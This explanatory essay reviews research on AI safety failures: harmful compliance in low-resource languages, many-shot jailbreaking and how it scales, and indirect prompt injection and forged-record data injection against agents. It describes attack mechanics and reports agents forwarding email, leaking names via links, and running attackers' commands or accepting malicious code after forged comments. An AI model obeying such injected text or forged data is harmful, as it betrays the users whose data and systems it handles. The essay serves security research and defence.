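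Bengali, Swahili and Javanese all have tens of millions of speakers or more, so good results in them are weak evidence about Hmong or Guarani. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven African languages, each with more than 10 million speakers, including isiXhosa, a close relative of Zulu. For part of the test, human translators corrected machine translations of 100 standard harmful requests. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of those requests that got harmful help.

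| Model | English | Swahili | isiXhosa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 8 | 27 | 30 |

Each percentage point here is a single request, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.2 did much better than its predecessor GPT-4o, and its rate of harmful answers in isiXhosa was far below GPT-4's 53% in Zulu, although the two tests used different requests and translation methods. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, gave harmful help on 58% of the Yoruba requests and only 2% of the English ones, a gap as wide as the one Yong and colleagues found in 2023.

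Translated requests may also differ from what speakers would ask. Akinode and colleagues had people in Nigeria write 343 further prompts about local institutions and conflicts, which native speakers then translated and adapted. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on about 12% of these on average, compared with 3% of the standard requests. Much of this rise was not due to language, since the English versions also drew harmful help 9% of the time. The researchers had already removed prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

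Models also still give the kind of unclear answers seen in 2023, which Akinode and colleagues call deflections. Across the models and prompt sets they compared, switching from English to African languages raised the rate of harmful answers only from 15.8% to 17.2%, but it raised deflections from 6% to 20% and lowered refusals from 78% to 63%. Judged only by attack success, the models would seem almost equally safe in English and African languages.

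Some of those deflections may become harmful answers as models improve. On the locally written Amharic prompts, xAI's Grok-3 deflected about half the time and gave harmful help on 13%. Its successor, Grok-4.3, deflected about a quarter of the time and gave harmful help on 18%. Better comprehension does not have to make a model less safe, since GPT-5.2 was both clearer and safer than GPT-4o on average. The result depends on whether the developer extends refusals to a language as the model gets better at understanding it.

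Translating a harmful request into a well-supported language can make it less effective. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, which compared English with Korean, elaborate jailbreaks produced answers that scored about 10 points lower for harm in Korean. Red-teamers had refined those prompts against mostly American models, and translation probably weakened them. When the researchers asked directly, without the jailbreaks, five proprietary models complied an average of 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five models with downloadable weights complied 6 points more often. Many models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, so some of this apparent safety was general caution.

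### Who checks the other languages

All these figures depend on the grader's ability to judge answers in the language. Akinode and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label most of the answers they collected, and had native speakers label five models' answers to 50 prompts. GPT-4.1 and the native speakers agreed 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The native speakers judged that GPT-5.2 had given harmful help on 26% of their prompts, compared with the 9% that GPT-4.1 found on the full set. Those 50 prompts may have been harder than the rest, but the automatic scores could still be missing a good deal of harm, so I trust the improvement between model generations more than the exact rates.

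 The native speakers' own labels support that improvement, since they put GPT-4o at 47%.

Governments ran into the same difficulty in a joint exercise reported in June 2025, when AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK, Kenya and elsewhere tested models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the exercise. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, it covered ten languages and two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and its lessons included the subjectivity of scoring, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic grading. Neither model was among the strongest of its time, so the exercise is more useful as a guide to testing methods than as evidence about leading products.

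Research on the problem still centres on English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of nearly 300 publications that found a widening gap in research attention between English and other languages. That gap can widen even while the best models become safer. Reviews that repeat old results can also make the present look worse than it is. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that weaknesses increase significantly in low-resource languages, and part of its evidence is the 79% figure for GPT-4 from 2023.

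A dataset that covers many languages may still have little material in any one of them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked claims of multilingual coverage language by language and often found them unsupported. In the two groups of African languages they studied, they found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content. They also report that, in attacks across languages, developers have largely dealt with harmful requests sent in a single message, but attacks spread over several messages still work. Lee and colleagues and Akinode and colleagues tested only single messages, so their better results do not cover longer conversations in Yoruba or Zulu.

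## Many-shot jailbreaking and longer context windows

In 2023, any tester with a translation tool could have checked how GPT-4 handled harmful requests in Zulu. Many-shot jailbreaking was much harder to find early because context windows were too short for the prompts it needed. They became long enough during 2023, when the largest reached 10 million tokens, according to the 2024 NeurIPS paper "Many-shot Jailbreaking" by Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic.

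In the main experiment, the longest prompts held about 200 examples in nearly 70,000 tokens, averaging roughly 340 tokens each, so a 4,000-token window would have held about a dozen. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most about 1% of questions with eight examples and at most 6% with 16. A red team in early 2023 could have filled the whole window with this attack and reasonably concluded that it barely worked.

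### Attacks with a handful of examples

Wei, Wang and Wang had already studied a weaker version of this attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (October 2023). They put one to five invented exchanges before each of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Vicuna answered none of the requests without these exchanges, 10% with one and 44% with five.

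This result was easy to discount. Vicuna was a weak model with light safety training, and an existing attack that added a computer-generated string of odd characters succeeded against it at least 98% of the time (though a simple filter could catch the string). The experiment also didn't show that five examples would work on GPT-4.

When Wei, Wang and Wang tested GPT-4 for a later version of their paper, it answered 1% of the test requests after five examples, 46% after ten and 81% after 20. They took the examples from the same dataset as the test requests, which may have made the attack easier. Even so, a tester who stopped at five examples would have seen almost no effect and missed a serious failure that appeared at ten.

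A short context window did not fully protect every model. Meta's Llama 2, with a window of 4,096 tokens, had room for only ten examples, but those ten made it answer 58% of the requests.

An attacker could not get around the limit by shortening the examples. When the researchers replaced each full answer with a single sentence agreeing to help, they could fit in more examples, but the model copied the pattern and stopped after one such sentence.

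### Hundreds of examples

To build longer prompts, Anthropic's researchers used a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled these, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the question they wanted answered, and sent everything as one prompt. This basic form of the attack needs API access, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

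The main test covered four kinds of harmful question. A grader built on Claude 2.0 classified each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 checked answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
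| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompts. The number of examples the attack needed also depended on the behaviour. In another test, after about eight examples of an assistant insulting people who had asked ordinary questions, Claude 2.0 did the same more than half the time. In a third, models answered yes-or-no questions designed to reveal traits such as psychopathy. With about 128 examples, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B gave answers indicating psychopathy close to 100% of the time. The weakness was therefore not specific to one company's training, although a "yes" on a personality test is far less dangerous than instructions for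 a weapon.

Some members of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. The best other attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded on 2%. Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks raised the success rate to around 40%.

An attacker who can't write examples of the material they want the model to produce can still succeed by using a varied set of other harmful examples. The researchers tested this by asking questions about deception after examples from other categories. Examples from all the other categories together worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples about discrimination alone did not work. For questions in most other categories, the mismatch made the attack somewhat weaker.

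### How the effect grows

Success rates are a poor way to study an attack that almost never works, because a tester sees only refusals. Anthropic's researchers therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a harmful answer they had already written. A language model computes this probability whether or not it would ever produce the answer. They found that it followed a power law:

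−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of examples in the prompt.
- P is the probability of the harmful answer after those examples, and log is the natural logarithm. Since log P is negative, the minus sign makes the left side positive, and it shrinks as the answer becomes more likely.
- E is the average over many questions and sets of examples.
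- C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start. When K is zero, C is the value of the left side after a single example.
- α sets how quickly further examples make the answer more likely.
- K is the level that the left side approaches as the number of examples grows without limit.

If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a log-log plot, with C determining its height and α its slope.

The paper shows the curves but doesn't list fitted values, so the numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose "yes" is the harmful answer to a yes-or-no question, with C = 32, α = 1 and K = 0. After five examples, the right side is 32/5 = 6.4, so the probability of "yes" is e^(−6.4), or about 0.17%. After 256 examples, the right side is 32/256 = 0.125, so the probability is e^(−0.125), or about 88%.

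In between, the probability is about 14% after 16 examples and 61% after 64. The formula has no threshold, since every doubling of n halves the right side, but a tester looking at sampled answers would seem to find one. At five examples the probability is about one in 600, so 100 attempts would most likely produce only refusals. The failure would seem to appear at around 16 examples, although its probability had been rising steadily from the start.

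Converting the formula into a success rate works here only because the answer is one word. For full answers to the malicious questions, the left side of the formula was still in the hundreds when Claude 2.0 was complying regularly. A harmful answer can be worded in so many ways that any particular wording remains extremely unlikely. These curves show how quickly an attack is getting stronger, but not how often it succeeds.

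A developer whose model had a small context window might in principle have measured the slope on short prompts and used it to predict the effect of longer ones. This would have been a better test than counting refusals, but the forecast would still have been risky because the results followed a straight line only after enough examples. Anthropic's researchers found that a formula with an extra term better described the results for the first few examples.

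### Why the weakness is tied to a useful ability

Customers often teach a model a task by giving it examples in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers tested this kind of learning on the pre-trained model behind Claude 2.0, using six harmless sets of questions on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. As the number of examples grew, the model's probability of giving the target answers followed the same kind of power law as in the jailbreak.

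Many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning both become more effective as the prompt includes more examples, and both follow power laws. The researchers took this as some evidence that the two share a mechanism, though it is only suggestive, since quite different processes can produce power laws. If they do share one, a developer cannot simply remove the weakness, because a model that ignored patterns in its prompt would also be worse at learning a customer's task.

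They also worked out how such a law might arise in a very simplified model. Suppose one component averages the information from all n examples, and the rest of the model uses that average to answer the question. With few examples the average is noisy. With more it gets closer to its long-run value, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/n. The expected success rate is then approximately

success rate after n examples ≈ limiting rate + c/n

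where c is a constant. The component does not need to detect harmful content for this to happen. Whether Claude 2.0 works this way is a question that the researchers left for later.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer a different account, in which the model estimates which task it has been given. It starts with a prior probability for each task and updates these probabilities with every example in the prompt. Arora and colleagues trained models to suppress a behaviour, then used examples to bring it back, and their formula accurately predicted when it would return.

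A simplified calculation shows why many-shot jailbreaking is a problem for safety training. Suppose the model initially assigns odds of one in a million to "this assistant answers harmful questions", and each example doubles them. The odds become even after about 20 examples. If further safety training makes the starting odds a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only about ten more examples. Real examples are surely less informative than this, but the training would still add much less protection than the thousandfold change suggests.

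Larger models were often more vulnerable. In Anthropic's tests of the Claude 2.0 family, they generally needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. Their values of α were higher, meaning they learned faster from the prompt. Developers therefore should not assume that a more capable model will resist the attack better. The effect of size did not hold for every kind of learning. In an older family of models, a formula in which α did not depend on size fitted two harmless question sets well.

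### Training models to resist

Safety training can change the power law by raising C, which makes a harmful answer less likely at every prompt length, or by lowering α, which slows the effect of adding examples.

In the invented example above, 256 examples produced a probability of 88%. If training doubles C from 32 to 64, an attacker reaches the same probability with 512 examples. If training instead halves α from 1 to 0.5, the attacker needs 65,536. Raising C therefore helps only while the context window is too short to hold the extra examples.

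Anthropic's researchers found that training raised C and left α largely unchanged. They tracked the curves during ordinary training on example conversations and during reinforcement learning. They then trained models on many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, rewarding harmless replies, and tested them on prompts of up to 30. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples still made them more likely at about the same rate. The researchers concluded that none of this training would give lasting protection, though they thought it might be enough for a model with a limited context window.

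A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had also worked on the Anthropic paper, trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks, with up to 65 examples, that ended in an appropriate reply. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

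They combined this training with input sanitisation, in which the company running the model removes the special markers that separate a user's turns from an assistant's, so an attacker has to invent substitute labels. Sanitisation alone stopped the jailbreaks in three of their four test sets, even with the longest prompts they used. Adding the training flattened the slope further and, in some sets, eliminated it. The trained model still learned harmless tasks from examples and refused fewer harmless requests than before.

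This contradicts the idea that training can only delay the attack. The results may differ because these researchers trained on much longer attacks than Anthropic did. They also tested only one small model, with 48 examples or fewer.

Their own projection is a reason for some caution. In the test set where the slope remained steepest, they estimated that jailbreaks would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the length needed. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama-3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the projected failure falls well within the range these models can use.

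### Changing the prompt

A company that runs a model can also add its own text to each prompt before the model reads it. In one test with 205 examples, Anthropic's researchers put a warning before and after the user's text, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured whether such warnings made the model refuse harmless requests.

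They also tried a defence proposed by Wei, Wang and Wang, which counters the attacker's examples with examples of the model refusing. Adding 20 refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%.

The position of the added text probably explains much of this difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed a single example of a refusal at different points in a many-shot prompt. Without the refusal, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B. That rate fell to 58% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end, just after the harmful question.

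Chen and colleagues also recorded the vectors that two small models computed for the same harmful question as they added examples to the prompt. With one example, the vector was among those for harmful requests. By 16 examples, it had moved steadily into the region for harmless ones. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra had found something similar for harmful requests in low-resource languages. In both cases the model could still refuse, but its vector for the input no longer resembled those for requests it would refuse.

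Chen and colleagues argue that the harmful examples act like a temporary round of training on harmful data, and that the final refusal pushes the model back. Their mathematics relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The defence added about 0.05 seconds to each reply on Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed how often that model refused harmless questions.

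### Harmful examples or sheer length

In Anthropic's explanation, the model learns from examples of an assistant complying, so the content of the examples should matter. Kim and colleagues questioned this. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text, added one of 50 harmful requests, and tested models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

Harmless questions and answers often worked as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. One example repeated hundreds of times also often worked as well, as did meaningless placeholder text. When the researchers filled the same window with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, the success rate depended mainly on the total length. The success rate often peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the limit of the window.

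If this is true in general, an attacker does not need to write harmful examples, and a filter that looks for them will miss much of the danger. Ordinary long documents could then weaken a model's safeguards too.

But most of these experiments began with a malicious instruction, which the researchers chose because it showed the pattern most clearly. With a safe instruction, the models resisted much better, and the attack's success rate rose mainly near the maximum length. The results may therefore partly reflect how length strengthens another jailbreak, the malicious instruction.

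Anthropic's test with mismatched topics, however, suggests that prompt length alone does not explain why the attack works. Examples about discrimination failed to make Claude 2.0 answer questions about deception, while an equal number of varied examples succeeded.

The two findings may be compatible, because the models had different training. Meta reported that it had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. Kim and colleagues found that in the pre-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples worked and harmless ones had little effect, as Anthropic's account predicts. In the post-trained version, harmful examples worked less well and harmless ones worked better. Meta's training plausibly dealt with the pattern Anthropic had described but left, or even worsened, a separate weakness to long prompts.

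### Results on newer models

Larger commercial models have become much more resistant to the standard attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests with no added defence, it succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding their final refusal example reduced both rates to between 4% and 5%.

The paper reports these results for 32 examples, but its figures for the two small models match the highest rates it reports at any prompt length, so it is unclear how many examples were used for the commercial results. Two other large models still became more vulnerable as the prompt grew. With 256 examples, the attack succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of requests to DeepSeek-V3.

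A capable attacker would probably have chosen another method. Chen and colleagues also tested Crescendo, which starts with innocent messages and gradually moves towards a harmful request. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 46% of requests from HarmBench and 100% of those from AdvBench, the dataset that Yong and colleagues had translated into Zulu. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded on 57% and 89%. Like a many-shot prompt, Crescendo builds up a context in which the harmful answer seems to follow naturally, but it doesn't need hundreds of prepared examples or an invented conversation history.

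These results are only weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are considerably newer than the ones tested. They also provide little evidence about very long prompts. At 340 tokens per example, Claude Fable 5.2's million-token window could hold about 2,900 examples, more than ten times as many as Chen and colleagues used.

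## Instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads

An indirect prompt injection can be one sentence on a web page, written by someone who has never used the product it affects. Many-shot jailbreaking, by comparison, requires the attacker to control a long prompt.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's reviews, and one reviewer has written an instruction for AI assistants to end their summaries with a fact about penguins. When the agent opens the hotel's page, that instruction enters the same context window as the user's request, and the model computes its output from everything in the window. If the instruction affects the output as a user's request would, the summary will end with a fact about penguins.

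Nobody has broken into anything. The reviewer used the comment box in the ordinary way, and the agent's software did its job.

The damage depends on what the agent can do next. A chatbot that can only search the web may mislead its user, which is serious if the subject is medicine. An agent with access to a mailbox can do much more harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. An agent might follow them when its user only wanted a summary of the inbox. The sender can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim.

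Removing the agent's ability to send messages does not fully stop this leak. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model that can only open web pages can still pass on a secret by including it in a URL it requests from the attacker's site.

### No fixed line between instructions and data

Developers use markers to label the parts of the context window, such as where the user's message ends and a tool's output begins, and they train the model to treat the two differently. But the markers are also tokens, and treating the parts differently is only a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

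Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe a successful attack with a formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

model(I, D + A) ≈ model(I + A, D)

where I is the instructions from the developer and user, D is the data the agent has gathered, and A is the attacker's text. A arrives as part of D, but the model responds almost as if it had been part of I.

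Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field meant for a surname. Programmers can prevent it because a database follows exact rules about which characters begin a command. They can neutralise those characters or send the surname separately from the command. English has no such characters, and almost any wording can work as a request.

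A developer also can't train the model to ignore everything on a page when deciding what to do. An agent that reads "closed until March" should stop trying to book a room for February, and an agent asked to install a program from its online guide has to follow instructions that a stranger wrote. How much a piece of text should influence the agent depends on what the user wanted, which the model has to infer.

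### From a translation prompt to Bing Chat

The weakness is older than today's agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a silly phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. The next day Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Goodside also tried warning GPT-3 in the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

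Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat" prompt injection. Most people who tried it at the time were tricking a model they were using themselves. An outsider could attack only through a program that fed strangers' text to the model, and few such programs existed. Willison (2022) noted the same day that pranksters had already derailed one of them, a GPT-3 bot on Twitter.

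Web browsing and tools gave outsiders much more opportunity to feed instructions to an AI model. Before companies released such products, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant with simulated tools for searching, opening web pages, handling email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They attacked it by hiding instructions in the material it read.

In one demonstration, an email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and send them the same text, so the attack could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another, the assistant fetched new instructions from a stand-in for an attacker's server and began to answer like a pirate. The researchers also made an assistant save part of an attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which brought the attack back.

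Researchers tested Bing Chat, a real product, by hiding instructions in the code of a web page and opening the page beside the chatbot in Microsoft's browser. The instructions told it to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. In one session, Bing Chat asked the user, a researcher posing as a journalist, about their plans and work. The researcher eventually gave a name, and the chatbot urged them to click a link that contained a scrambled version of it.

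Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a web page. Microsoft had filtered users' messages because it expected attacks to come from users.

These demonstrations proved that the attacks were possible, but the researchers did not measure how often the attacks worked. The mock tools returned prepared content, and the researchers tested Bing Chat on their own pages. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was much less effective in larger programs.

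### Crude attacks and practised ones

Later tests did measure success rates, which vary greatly with the attacker's skill. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected instructions that real websites had planted for AI systems and tried them on 13 models summarising web pages. Across 5,200 trials, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models given the page as plain text. When the page kept structural cues, such as the markup that separates a heading from a hidden comment, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

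Nearly all of these planted instructions simply told the model to drop its task and do something else, an obvious pattern for developers to train against. People who compete to break models write better ones. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions to do this, and selected 1,804 of the submitted attacks that worked on several models. It worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and model developers to turn them into a benchmark of 37 scenarios. The attacks aim to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money.

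In benchmark results from September 2026, a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15.

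Anthropic published all these comparisons, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and it tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection. The figures still depend on the set of attacks used. Claude Opus 5's 15-attempt rate was 2.0% in July and 4.8% by September, after Gray Swan's update had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results.

### One attempt and many

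An attacker with 15 attempts, like one who tries a harmful request in several languages, needs only one success. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for the late-2025 model. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and over 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

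The formula overshoots because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on every task in the half that can be attacked, but the overall rate stays near 50%. The rate for many attempts therefore depends mainly on how many tasks an attacker can break at all, while the rate for one attempt also depends on how reliably each attack works.

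The single-attempt rate applies to an attacker who has one chance to place text in a company's shared document, while the higher rate for repeated attempts applies to one who can keep sending different emails to the same agent. Each attempt adds to the risk of detection. Even at a single-attempt rate of 0.1%, an email that reached 100,000 agents would compromise about 100 of them.

The success rate of an attack also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in one restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 78.6% only to 57.1%.

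### Attackers that learn

Developers can train a model against a fixed set of attacks, so the model may do well on that set and still fail against a new attack. Anthropic warns about this in its system card, citing *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025), a paper on adaptive attacks that get past published defences.

So Gray Swan also built Shade, an automated attacker that improves by trial and error. Anthropic reports Shade's results on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on a wider range of attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning. "Probes" are detectors that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

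| Model | First attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

The share of attempts that Opus 5 resisted fell from 97% to 9%, and the main change was the attacker. The ranking of models also depends on the test. Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the four models without probes, but on Gray Swan's benchmark in July it had been about three times as easy to attack as Opus 5.

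Anthropic fairly describes this test as highly permissive. Shade trained on the same scenarios used to score it, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target's exact set-up and cannot try 200 times unnoticed. The results show what a well-resourced attacker might eventually manage, but they are a poor estimate of the risk an ordinary user faces today.

The Fable 5.1 figures include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate filter meant to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking sent about 64% of the requests to the older model. Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The filter may have diverted the more aggressive attacks, so this comparison probably makes Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is. Fable 5.1's users get the combined system,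 in which the hacking filter had increased their exposure to hidden instructions.

### Attacks that forge facts

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it an order. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, in which the attacker disguises text as a fact the agent has reason to trust.

An email reaches the model as a record with labelled fields. The email service fills in the sender's address, so the agent can normally rely on it. The sender, however, can write anything in the body. In agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another whose sender field contains a colleague's address. Ordinary software treats this text as the body of one email, but the model may read it as two emails, the second from the colleague.

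If T is the trusted part of the data and U the untrusted part, a successful attack has this form:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

The agent continues with the task its user gave it, but works from false information. A language model can mistake a forged record for a real one even if the punctuation is wrong, an error that would make a database reject the record.

Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with simple questions about records, such as who wrote the first comment. When the models read records in the format that most tools use, they gave the forged answer in 31% to 43% of attacks. When they read lists of the buttons on a web page, the range was 33% to 100%.

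They also attacked real products. The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ran an attacker's command after reading a comment forged to look like it came from a software project's maintainer. Another attack put a fake record of a code review in the description of a proposed change. The agents assumed the review had been done and accepted malicious code without examining it. In web browsers, forged buttons made Claude in Chrome and two other agents click where the attacker wanted.

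In a simulated office with email, files and banking, 0.2% of 935 older injections that gave orders succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.2, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern in 2023, when it resisted harmful requests encoded in Base64 but answered those written in Zulu.

The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. This is easy to find out for open-source tools and for programs that run on the attacker's own computer. Formats used only on a company's servers are harder to discover, and the researchers had to use jailbreaks to extract some of them from the models.

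### What the defences give up

Choi and colleagues ran the same 108 attacks against published defences. All the agents used GPT-5.2, which already had training against injected orders.

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own training only | The model has learned to give less weight to orders in outside material. | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier scans incoming text for injected orders. | 50.0 |
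| AlignmentCheck | A second model compares the agent's actions with the user's request. | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | The agent fixes its plan before it reads outside material. | 40.7 |
| Randomised field names | Each genuine label carries random characters that an attacker cannot guess. | 28.7 |
| CaMeL without policies | The model that chooses actions never sees the raw outside text. | 25.0 |
| Progent | Written rules limit which actions the agent can take. | 22.2 |
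| CaMeL, strict version | The system tracks where each piece of data came from, and rules limit its use. | 0.0 |

Training puts little burden on the user, and the 0.2% rate for injected instructions shows that it can work well against known attacks. But it offers no guarantee, and Shade's results show how much a rate can rise when the attacker improves. Training also teaches a model to separate instructions from data, which doesn't help when the data itself is false.

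Detectors have to recognise an attack by its appearance. Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 injected orders and none of the 108 data injections. A detector that looks for more patterns will also stop more harmless pages. When Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for phrases typical of prompt injection, fewer than half of the 31,206 matches were genuine injections. The others included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

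AlignmentCheck misses these attacks for a different reason. It checks for actions that do not fit the user's request, but an agent working from a forged fact is still doing what the user asked. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 attacks, only one of them for the right reason.

A stricter approach limits what the agent can do, whatever it reads. Progent's rules cut the attacks' success rate by more than half, and the agent still completed 81.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the rules. But someone has to write rules that fit every tool and situation, and any gap lets attacks through.

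CaMeL develops an idea Willison proposed in April 2023. One model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools, and passes on only the values it extracts, such as a date or an address. A second model chooses the actions without seeing the text. This blocks injected instructions, but the first model can still extract a forged address. The strict version of CaMeL guards against this by controlling where each value can go. It stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, so most customers would probably switch it off.

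The remaining safeguard is to ask the user before acting. All three coding agents asked for confirmation by default before running a command, but Choi and colleagues found that this was not enough. The agent used the forged comment to explain its proposed action, which made the action look sensible. A developer could check the original page, but a user who has to recheck everything gains little from an agent.

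Anthropic relies more on software for this. Its "auto mode", now the default in Claude Code, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

### Whether anyone can solve it completely

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's July 2026 report that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. With auto mode off, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. The article also mentions that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The security expert Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

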